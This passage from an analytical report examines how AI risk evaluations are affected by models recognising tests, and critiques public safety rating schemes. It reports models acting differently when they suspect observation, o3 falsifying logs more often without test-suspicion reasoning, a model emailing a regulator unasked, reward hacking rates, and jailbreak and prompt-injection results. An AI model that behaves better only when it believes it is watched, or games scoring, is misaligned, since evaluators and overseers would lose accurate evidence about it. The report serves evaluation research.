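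Nobody knows how accurate these readings are. Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness and found that it agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that probes on six open-weight models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. But the probes hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random direction in the activations would give.

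To get a label they could check predictions against, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training stopped the model from discussing the test or the symbol in its reasoning. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that came before it, using three kinds of tool that had never been trained on its meaning. The best versions of the three kinds reached median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts, and all three were close to chance on one set. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results.

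The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to a multiple-choice knowledge test but only 5.0% of replies to HarmBench, the set of harmful requests. It followed the signs of an exam rather than the suspicion that somebody was testing the model's values, and that suspicion matters more for a risk grade. The experiment therefore shows that these tools can miss a fairly obvious kind of awareness, but not how well they detect the subtler kind or how well Anthropic's own tool works.

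Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 still describes rates of test awareness in that model and Opus 4.8 as "significant, and not always verbalized". All measurements in this section are for models released before September 2026.

### Changing what the model believes

The clearest evidence that awareness of a test affects behaviour comes from a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as falsifying a log. When they removed the reasoning in which o3 suspected a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, so the second change is not the exact reverse of the first, but in both cases o3 took covert actions less often when its reasoning mentioned a test.

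Suppose that o3's rate in use is 24.2% and its rate in the test is 13.2%. The first is 1.83 times the second. On a scale whose boundaries are a factor r apart, the number of boundaries that a change of this size crosses is, on average,

ln 1.83 / ln r,

if measured rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That is 0.87 boundaries when r is two and 0.26 when r is ten. The change is too small to cross two boundaries on either scale. The grade is therefore one level too good about seven times in eight on the fine scale, and about one time in four on the coarse one. On the seven-level scale used earlier, with boundaries doubling from 1% to 32%, o3 moves from the grade between 8% and 16% to the next one up. With boundaries at 1%, 10% and 100%, it stays where it was.

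If an evaluator knew that awareness of the test always lowers the rate, by a factor of at most 1.83, they could report a range from the measured rate to 1.83 times that rate. With grade boundaries a factor of two apart, this range fits inside one grade only if the measured rate is less than 9% above the lower boundary. With boundaries a factor of ten apart, it fits if the measured rate is up to 5.5 times the lower boundary. If awareness could raise or lower the rate by a factor of up to 1.83, the boundaries would have to be at least 3.4 times apart, by the k² rule from the discussion of mismatched prompts.

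The factor of 1.83 is a weak basis for such an allowance. It comes from one old model, tested in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Removing written suspicion also leaves any unwritten suspicion in place, so the full effect may be larger.

Anthropic also tried to suppress unspoken recognition of tests. In an early version of Mythos Preview, it weakened the activation directions associated with testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more often with human misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without this intervention, so its rank relative to them stayed the same, although its absolute grade might have changed.

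Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026), also used steering on a model they had trained to add type hints to its code during tests but not in use. Adding a vector to the model's activations made it behave during a test as it did in use. An evaluator who has access only to outputs cannot add such a vector or edit the model's reasoning.

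Outside evaluators can change the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues found that a line telling their model it was not in an evaluation cut the rate of the § symbol to below 1% on every set of prompts. But a line saying it was in real use only reduced the rate on the knowledge test from 99.7% to 98.3%. Such a line works only if the model believes it, and a more suspicious model might take an unprompted denial as a sign of a test.

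Rewriting the whole prompt is less conspicuous than editing a trace. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use and compared the replies. With the rewritten prompts, refusals rose by 12.82%, and deception by Claude 4.1 Opus fell by 29.11%. These models behaved worse when the prompt looked like a test, whereas o3 behaved better. New wording can also change the replies for reasons unrelated to awareness, so this method isolates the effect of awareness less well than editing a trace does.

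Other results also disagree about whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. In one test from the metagaming study, o3 learns that a high score would block its release. Between the late stage of ability training and release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing stated awareness of being tested changed the models' answers little or not at all. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that nothing there has consequences. Even a high risk grade for general conduct may therefore be wrong, because a model that falsifies a log in an obviously fake company might not do so in a real one.

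### Apollo's case for deeper access

In its May 2026 paper, Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume test awareness is always present and materially affects any result they get with black-box access. The paper is mainly about loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Apollo notes that recent models from several companies mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and that the o3 and Mythos Preview experiments show this belief can change behaviour. It argues that reading the reasoning will not be enough, because some awareness is unspoken and more capable models will probably conceal it better.

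Apollo therefore asks for access to raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a company weakens its model's test awareness during safety testing, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

Apollo sells evaluations of this kind and says it has worked with all the frontier laboratories, so it would gain from rules that required such access. Its main premise is still sound for staged tests of loss of control. As with any honeypot, good behaviour in such a test cannot by itself justify a low risk grade for the model's general conduct.

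Apollo's conclusion is broader than its evidence. Most turns in the Mythos Preview audits showed no signs of awareness, and Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness. "Materially affects" also doesn't specify the direction or size of the effect, and both have varied between experiments. Deeper access would not necessarily reveal them, since the tools in the § experiment often failed to detect awareness. The strongest argument for deeper access is that it lets evaluators use editing and steering to measure the effect on behaviour directly.

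### Making the test more realistic

Test awareness matters much less if a model can't distinguish a test from real use, and an evaluator with output access can at least try to make tests that realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Petri, in which one AI model plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the tested model calls. Before each move, the modified version drafts a message, asks a copy of the tested model what looks fake about it, and rewrites it. The copy then picks the more realistic draft. Four such chains run in parallel, with two rounds of criticism each, and the winning draft is used in the conversation.

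To measure success, the researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the copy could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. With ordinary Petri audits, it chose the audit 10% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8, 1% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new method raised these rates to 26%, 7%, 6% and 23%, but Opus 4.8 still picked out the real conversation 93% of the time. All four models also mentioned being tested less often, so counting those mentions would have made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

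For coding tests, the researchers ran each model inside its company's real coding software instead of an imitation. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%, but the gains of one or two points for Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were not statistically significant. Combining this with the critique method raised the rate for GPT-5.5 from 0.1% to 9%. Even when an audit began with the first message of a real coding session, neither method alone raised the rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

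In more realistic audits, the judges' scores for concerning behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, but it no longer did this in the realistic versions. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits but went along with harm that was part of routine work. So part of the change came from the scenarios themselves rather than from whether the models believed they were real. The audits also drifted from their assigned subjects, especially for GPT-5.5.

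The method requires about the same resources as extending an ordinary audit from 30 turns to 235. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the longer audits uncovered more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. The extra turns are therefore more useful to an evaluator trying to establish a minimum level of misbehaviour in the tested scenarios, while one trying to justify a low grade needs realism.

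Some suspicion of being tested doesn't make a grade less accurate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness that comes from the task from awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment. If users send the same strange tasks in real use, the model will be suspicious there too, and the test remains a fair sample. An evaluator should therefore aim to match the level of suspicion in real use rather than eliminate it.

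### Replaying real conversations

Replays, in which a model rewrites its last reply in a real conversation, come closest to a test that the model can't tell from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify such replays, and it called 5.12% of them tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It expressed awareness of an alignment test in 0.007% of replays, 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of traditional tests for scheming. For ordinary chat, this is strong evidence against Apollo's blanket assumption, because replays gave the model almost no more reason to suspect a test than real use does.

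In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but an outside evaluator usually has to start from public ones. Those in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a newer model would be continuing text in another model's style. Li and colleagues found that the original writer still affected how real a conversation looked after they replaced up to nine of its last messages. WildChat also contains many prompts that resemble tests, and 9.5% of an unmodified Qwen model's replies to WildChat prompts showed suspicion that it was being tested.

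Replays of WildChat were still useful for predicting how often models misbehave. Across three GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. For misaligned behaviour alone, the error was a factor of 3.1 when the judge could not see reasoning traces and 2.5 when it could, but the difference was not statistically significant. An error of 2.44 crosses one or two grade boundaries if they are a factor of two apart, and at most one if they are a factor of ten apart. Most of that error may not come from the models recognising the test, but any error that crosses a boundary still produces the wrong grade.

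Ordinary chats are of limited use for assessing loss of control because they rarely give a model a chance to disable oversight or copy itself. Coding agents have more chances, but replaying their work means simulating the files and services they use. OpenAI did this well enough that a judge model chose the simulated continuation over the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% with a basic simulator. The improvement depended on the original session records, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results, none of which an evaluator can get with a customer's API key.

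Another approach is to replay a real session and add the test at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one such method, LURE, as approaching the realism of genuine conversations. Ivanov, one of LURE's two creators, says he made his scheming tests indistinguishable from production data. An outside evaluator with a supply of real agent sessions could use this method to place dangerous opportunities in a realistic setting. But the grade depends on the added request, which is the part most likely to look artificial.

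An evaluator with output access can run each dangerous scenario in a plainly artificial version and a realistic one, then publish both violation rates and how often the model recognises the realistic version as a test. If the rates differ by a factor of three, risk grades with boundaries a factor of two apart are too fine for that behaviour. If the rates agree, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the model didn't recognise the realistic version as a test. If it still did so 93% of the time, both rates may reflect only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

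## Public rating schemes built on model outputs

Few buyers will read separate violation rates for an artificial scenario and a realistic one, so several organisations publish a single letter or number for each model. They base these ratings mostly on prompts and replies. AILuminate is the easiest of these schemes to check, because MLCommons, the nonprofit consortium that runs it, publishes its rule for turning replies into grades.

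### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to a prompt designed to elicit one. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard. MLCommons keeps these 12,000 prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to them. It also has a practice set of the same size from the same pool.

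Three suppliers wrote the prompts, which imitate two kinds of user. One asks directly for harmful help. The other knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each test is one prompt and one reply. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted the attack to one model would get a substantially higher violation rate, so the grades are weak evidence of how a model would respond to skilled attackers.

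A panel of judge models labels each reply. Some are guard models, which developers build to filter harmful text, and others are general language models with special instructions. MLCommons trained the panel on replies that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It doesn't reveal which models are on the panel or how it combines their votes, because a developer could otherwise use the same panel as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

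If S is the percentage of a system's replies that the panel flags, and S₍ref₎ is the same percentage for a reference system, the grade depends on S and on the ratio

S* = S / S₍ref₎.

The reference system is based on the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Its score, overall and for each hazard, is the worse of their two scores. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* gives the boundaries in percent, shown here for two hazards.

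| Grade | Rule | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* up to 0.5 | 0.1% to 4.9% | 0.1% to 15.1% |
| Good | S* from 0.5 to 1.5 | 4.9% to 14.7% | 15.1% to 45.2% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to 3 | 14.7% to 29.4% | 45.2% to 90.3% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | above 29.4% | above 90.3% |

These boundaries imply a reference rate of 9.8% for hate and 30.1% for weapons, the lowest and highest of the 12. On the French test, a system would still be rated "Good" if the panel flagged 45% of its replies about indiscriminate weapons. It would be rated "Poor" only if the panel flagged more than nine in ten. Some flags are false alarms, so the true rates are probably lower, but a reader who sees only "Good" is unlikely to guess that it allows a flag rate as high as 45%.

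"Very Good" is by far the widest grade in relative terms. Its upper boundary is 49 times its lower one for hate and 151 times for weapons, while "Good" spans a factor of three and "Fair" a factor of two. A system that the panel flags on 0.2% of weapons prompts gets the same grade as one flagged on 15%. The scale therefore makes almost no distinctions among the safest systems and its finest ones among systems that fail often, where a test of a given size can support them.

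Because most boundaries depend on the reference system, a grade can change when the model does not. Today, a system is graded "Good" if 6% of its replies to the French hate prompts are flagged. If small open-weight models improved until the reference rate fell to 2%, the same replies would be graded "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues want expectations to rise in this way, and a buyer choosing among current systems may want that too. But a changing reference makes grades from different years hard to compare unless MLCommons also publishes the underlying percentages.

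MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Gemma 2 9b, a small open-weight model from Google, "Very Good" in English, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but rates GPT-4o only "Good". The reference also explains this result, because Gemma counts as an accessible system. It could get "Very Good" only by being the best accessible system, with at most half the violation rate of the second best. A grade of "Good" in English therefore means that a system does about as well as the second-best small open-weight model in the test.

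The overall grade counts every violation equally. If the panel flags 240 of 12,000 replies, the overall score is 2% whether the system failed on 20 prompts for each hazard or on 240 of the 1,000 prompts about weapons. In specialised advice, a reply can count as a violation just because it lacks a disclaimer, and it weighs as much as instructions for a bomb. The hazard grades partly correct for this, but MLCommons assigns each violation to the hazard of the prompt, so if a prompt about defamation elicits help with fraud, the failure counts as defamation.

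A system that refused every request would also do very well on AILuminate, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a model helps with harmless requests. Ghosh and colleagues found a related problem in a pilot study with images, where some open systems appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version might understand the request and comply, so the good grade would be weak evidence about the safeguards.

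### Whether 1,000 prompts can establish "Excellent"

Justifying a hazard grade of "Excellent" takes strong evidence that the true violation rate is no more than 0.1%, which 1,000 prompts can't provide. Even with no violations, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. MLCommons, however, awards the grade on the observed rate. Ghosh and colleagues set the boundary at 0.1% or less, so a system with one violation in 1,000 would also qualify. The goal on the public scale is less than 0.1%, which would allow no violations in 1,000 prompts.

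A system with a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the boundary, has a 20% chance of producing at most one violation in 1,000 replies. If its true rate is 0.3% for all 12 hazards, the looser rule would, on average, give it "Excellent" by luck on two or three of them, even with a perfect judge. MLCommons doesn't allow developers to run the official test on demand, which at least stops them from repeating it until they get a lucky result.

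The overall grade is better supported because it rests on 12,000 prompts. With six or fewer violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be below 0.1%. The grading rule would allow up to 12, so a system with seven to 12 violations could be graded "Excellent" without firm evidence that its true rate is below 0.1%.

No system in the first English release got that grade. Ghosh and colleagues describe the boundary as an ideal beyond what current systems achieve, but errors by the judges could also prevent systems from getting the grade. If a panel wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe replies, a system that never broke the standard would get about 24 flags, and its chance of getting 12 or fewer would be less than 1%.

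Ghosh and colleagues report that the panel has a high false-alarm rate because they designed it to let as few violations through as possible. But the paper's appendix, a checklist of ways a benchmark can fail, lists a low false-alarm rate as a safeguard already in place. The two statements may use "high" and "low" differently. Whether the top grade's boundary can work at all depends on the actual rate, which MLCommons could publish without revealing which models are on the panel. Alternatively, people could check every flagged reply, which would be manageable for any system close to the boundary, but according to the checklist, MLCommons has not adopted this.

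### Whether the judges' errors cancel

Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms have much less effect on the other grades, because the same judges also assess the reference system. Dividing one score by the other would then remove most of the error. If p and r are the true violation rates of the system and the reference, and s and f are again the shares of violations caught and of safe replies wrongly flagged, the observed ratio is

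S* = [p·s + (1 − p)·f] / [r·s + (1 − r)·f].

The errors cancel completely only when the false-alarm rate f is zero. A detection rate s below 1, on its own, lowers both scores by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. False alarms add nearly the same amount to both scores, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

Suppose a system breaks the standard in 0.5% of its replies, the reference does so in 2%, and the judges catch 95% of violations but wrongly flag 2% of safe replies. The true ratio is 0.25, which would earn the system "Very Good". But the judges flag about 2.5% of the system's replies and 3.9% of the reference's, so the observed ratio is 0.64 and the system gets "Good". Even a system that never broke the standard would have an observed ratio of 0.52 and get the same grade. A system with a true rate of 8% has a true ratio of 4 and should get "Poor", but its observed ratio of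 2.4 earns it "Fair".

The judges' errors cancel out much better when the reference rate is high. If the judges had the same error rates on the French test, the true reference rate for weapons would be about 30%. To be rated "Very Good", a system would need a true rate below 46% of the reference's, close to the intended 50%. For hate, where the reference rate is lower, the threshold would be 37%. If the judges flagged 5% of safe replies instead of 2%, a system that gave no unsafe replies would still have 5% of its replies flagged. That is above the 4.9% boundary for hate, so the system could not be rated "Very Good".

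Shared errors cancel fairly well for systems with high violation rates, but not for the safest ones. As the reference system improves, the cancellation will get worse unless the judges also improve.

Dividing by the reference also assumes that the judges are equally accurate on both systems. The checklist includes the risk that judges make more mistakes on some systems than on others. Division cannot correct for this difference, which is plausible when one system gives short refusals and another gives long, hedged answers.

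Sampling error is a smaller problem at the French rates. If the panel flags 30 of a system's 1,000 replies to hate prompts and 98 of the reference system's, the ratio is 0.31, with a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.46, which fits inside "Very Good". The interval assumes independent prompts, but it may be too narrow because the suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others. Ghosh and colleagues also found that judge error was the largest source of uncertainty they had observed.

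MLCommons acknowledges that the error band around a score can span several grades, yet its public list gives each system only one. The list warns readers that uncertainty is "significant" and that a good result has "negative predictive power" only, meaning that the test has found no critical weakness. That warning fits the evidence well, but it conflicts with a grade like "Excellent".

### New languages and deliberate attacks

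The grading rule has barely changed since the first release. In February 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced version 1.1, which added French. In mid-2026 MLCommons still called the safety test v1.0 and used the same five grades, although it now describes the full practice set as public. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the AILuminate family has since grown to 109 tested models and 59,624 prompts, and that work on agents is under way. The English results for named systems still include models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

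A trial version in Chinese shows how many of the five grades are in practical use. MLCommons tested 15 unnamed systems and rated three "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". One way to measure the spread is the effective number of grades,

G = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of systems in grade k. G is 5 if the systems are spread evenly over five grades and 1 if they all share one. Here it is 2.4. A low figure isn't a fault if the systems really are similar, and a scheme that spread them evenly over five grades might only be grading noise. But a buyer learns less from a "Good" grade when two thirds of the systems have it.

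The largest addition is a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 39 unnamed systems answered ordinary harmful prompts and then prompts modified by attacks. Three systems were graded "Very Good" on the ordinary prompts, but none was graded above "Good" under attack. The attacks lowered the grades of 35 systems, 29 of them by one level and six by two.

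Even these wide grades are valid only for a stated kind of attacker. Under attack, five systems fell from "Good" to "Poor", which means the panel flagged them at least twice as often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that safety performance fell in every model tested. If it refers to the same results, four other systems got worse without changing grade.

The jailbreak grade is also a minimum estimate of weakness, because it covers only the attacks MLCommons chose. In a preliminary study in the original AILuminate paper, techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others. A fixed set of attacks can therefore underestimate one model's weakness more than another's, so the grades may even rank two models in the wrong order.

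Models that outsiders can reach only through an API are harder to rate. MLCommons tests such a service as a whole, including any filters the provider has added, and lists it separately from standalone models. Testing it sends the hidden prompts to the provider's servers, and the checklist counts this as a threat to the test. MLCommons also left out systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met its criteria, because the providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. A buyer can't tell how a missing system would have done.

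### Letter grades made from averages

RiskRubric, a scheme from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, grades AI models from A to F. It combines scores for six qualities, which it calls pillars, into a total from 0 to 100. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, describes tests with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts. The Transparency pillar instead rests on published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms.

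If none of 200 adversarial prompts succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 1.5%. If ten succeeded, the 95% interval would run from 2.4% to 9.0%. A test of that size can support broad grades for resistance to attack, but it has little power to distinguish between models that rarely fail. Sima did not say how the prompts were divided between jailbreaks, privacy and harmful content, but each category would have fewer than 200.

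RiskRubric's pillars and their weights changed in 2026. Catteddu (2026) explains in *RiskRubric Updates* that Excessive Agency, which covers whether a system stays within its permitted scope, replaces Reputation. Security now has a weight of 20%, and the other five pillars have 16% each. If the total is a weighted average, as these figures imply, a model that scores 90 on every old pillar has an old total of 90. If it scores 50 on Excessive Agency and still scores 90 on the other pillars, its new total is 83.6, although the model has not changed.

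A weighted average also lets good documentation make up for bad behaviour. Under the new weights, a model that behaves perfectly but scores zero for Transparency gets 84. So does a model with full marks for Transparency and about 81 for everything else. A company that offers its model only through an API and discloses little can lose up to 16 points however its model behaves. That may be a reasonable penalty for a buyer to impose, but two models that score 84 could have very different violation rates.

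The new version does more than most schemes to separate the grade from the strength of the evidence. Several organisations, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, will run their own testing tools, called scanners, under common rules. They must keep their raw results for audit, disclose when they score their own products, and get stable scores when repeating a test. A confidence index will depend on how many scanners contributed to a score.

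The number of scanners is a rough guide to assurance because it doesn't reflect how much their scores differ. Scores of 92, 84 and 76 have the same count and average as three scores of 84. Agreement between scanners would be more informative, but only about errors they don't share. If all three examine only the model's final replies, none can detect whether the model held back, and adding more scanners with the same limitation wouldn't help.

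The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases its new risk scores on impact, likelihood and the success rate of attacks. Only the success rate comes directly from outputs. Impact and likelihood depend on who would use or attack the system and what harm would result, so the score is closer to expected harm than to a violation rate.

EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* grades 17 models from A to D based on their total scores, with boundaries at 80, 65 and 50. Each total equals the plain average of three component scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A with 81, while Claude Opus 4.6, two points lower at 79, gets a B. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale also gets a B with 65, although it is 14 points below Opus.

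Of the 17 models, 15 get a B, so the effective number of grades is 1.6. The component scores vary much more than the letter grades. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 48, 96 and 68, which would be a D, an A and a B on the same scale, but its average is a B. A buyer who cares about one kind of risk would learn more from three coarse component grades than from one total out of 100.

### Indexes and rankings

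Concordia AI, a safety organisation in China, uses a continuous index. Its first quarterly report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI gives models capability scores, safety scores and a risk index in each area. The capability tests include questions about hazardous knowledge and exercises in exploiting software, and the safety tests measure refusals, resistance to 31 jailbreak methods, and honesty.

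Combining a model's capability and safety scores makes sense, because a capable model with weak safeguards is more dangerous than a weak model with none. But output tests tend to understate capability and overstate safety, since better elicitation could raise the first score and a better attack could lower the second. A combined index is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of risk.

Such an index can also be very sensitive to errors in the safety score for the safest models. A simple illustration, which is not Concordia's published formula, is risk = C × (1 − S), where C is capability and S is safety. With C at 80 and S at 0.90, the risk is 8. If S is really 0.87, the risk is 10.4, or 30% more. An error of three points in C would change the original risk by less than 4%. Readers could not judge from the index's decimal places how accurately anyone had measured the safeguards.

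Concordia reports that frontier risks rose sharply over the previous year, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures compare the highest risk index that any model had reached by each date. This running maximum can never fall, and it tends to rise as evaluators test more models, even if the typical model stays the same. Concordia's results by model family are more mixed. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three of the four areas.

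The running maximum is the right measure for someone worried about the most dangerous model available. But it can't show that models in general have become riskier, and when the tests are noisy, part of the top model's lead may be due to chance.

Concordia treats open-weight and API-only models alike and finds their capability and safety scores generally similar. Models with equal scores can still pose different risks, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it. In experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered knowledge that prompts could not. A good safety score therefore covers less of what attackers could do with an open-weight model, since they have deeper access to it than an evaluator who only sends prompts.

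This problem remains even with fewer levels. Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, but a green grade for a dangerous capability would still require an upper limit on that capability, which failed attempts can't establish.

Other schemes don't assign grades. Scale AI's *Fortress* ranks models by their average risk score on more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. A panel of judge models applies a separate rubric to each prompt. If each reply either passed or failed, two models scoring near 20% would have to differ by about 3.5 percentage points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation for the gap. Comparing them prompt by prompt would reduce that margin, but the order of models within about a point of each other would still be uncertain.

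Fortress pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless version. A model that refused everything would get the best possible risk score and the worst possible over-refusal score. Fortress can therefore detect blanket refusal, which AILuminate cannot, and it requires no more access than a customer has.

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, released in December 2026, reports results on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026), the security company behind it, funds the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, which it needs because it also evaluates models privately for AI companies. Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose models it tests.

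iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between the first two models, but not for the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results support sorting models into low and high rates much better than they support ranking the leading models.

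For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the published figure is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3%. If each batch of 15 attacks had an independent 2.3% chance of success, at least one of ten batches would succeed in about 21% of cases. Real attacks aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or run out of ideas, but an evaluator who bases a grade on this figure still has to state the number of attempts.

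### Whether the schemes agree

| Scheme | Main evidence | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Replies to hidden prompts | Five grades, overall and by hazard |
| RiskRubric | Replies, disclosures and licence terms | Total from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F |
| EuroSafeAI's grades | Three component scores | Total from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to D |
| Concordia's index | Benchmarks for capability and safety | Continuous index for each of four risks |
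| Fortress | Replies to adversarial and harmless prompts | Two continuous scores and a ranking |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Replies and behaviour as agents | Results on each of 17 benchmarks |

Two schemes that measured the same underlying risk would usually agree on the same model. The published results allow only a limited comparison, because the schemes tested different models at different times. Within AILuminate, Gemma 2 9b is graded "Very Good" in English and "Good" in French. This shows that a grade given in one language may not apply in another. It doesn't show that the model is less safe in French, because the prompts, the judges' accuracy and the reference rate can all differ between languages.

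Concordia used two tests of whether models refuse harmful biology prompts. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio. If both tests covered the same models, at least a quarter of them were above 80% on one test and not on the other. Both tests use outputs to measure nearly the same property, and neither is obviously wrong, so a grade with a boundary at 80% would depend heavily on which test the evaluator chose.

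The schemes agree more often at the level of companies. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI take the top five places in EuroSafeAI's table and the top seven for reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker, and Concordia rates both families as consistently low risk. But Google's models lead on prompt injection, and AILuminate placed GPT-4o below a small Google model. These patterns may reflect real differences in how companies train their models, or they may reflect shared gaps in testing, since an attack that every scheme leaves out would not affect any of their rankings.

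Coarse scales can also make two schemes seem to agree more than they do. If both put 15 of 17 models in one grade and one in each of two others, independent assignments would match for about 78% of the models. If both instead spread their grades as in AILuminate's Chinese results, the figure would be 50%. Agreement on 80% of models therefore means little without subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A better test would give both schemes the same models, including some with known faults, and compare the underlying scores as well as the grades.

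### Grades for companies

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, also uses letter grades, but it rates companies and relies largely on documents and expert judgement. Social Media Today's *Assessing the Safety of AI Projects* lists six areas from an earlier edition: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

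Outputs could provide much of the evidence for current harms and perhaps some for risk assessment. But testing more prompts can't show whether a company has a plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities, how it lobbies on regulation, or what it discloses. Policies and public records are the direct evidence for those questions.

A company's grade doesn't necessarily apply to its models, however, since even a careful company can release a model with a serious flaw. A secretive company can also release a model that rarely breaks a content standard, so a low company grade is compatible with a "Very Good" from AILuminate. Averaging the two grades would produce a number with no clear meaning, but a buyer could use them together, because the company grade bears on how likely the developer is to find and fix a problem that an outside test has missed.

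## What evaluators of frontier models have concluded, and with what access

Organisations that test the newest models for dangerous abilities include METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California; the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. They rarely give letter grades, and most of their conclusions are coarser than a scale from A to F, although they usually have far more access than a customer with an API key.

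METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer and three without company involvement. Those three all cover DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. None of the 15 covers a closed model tested without the company's help. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

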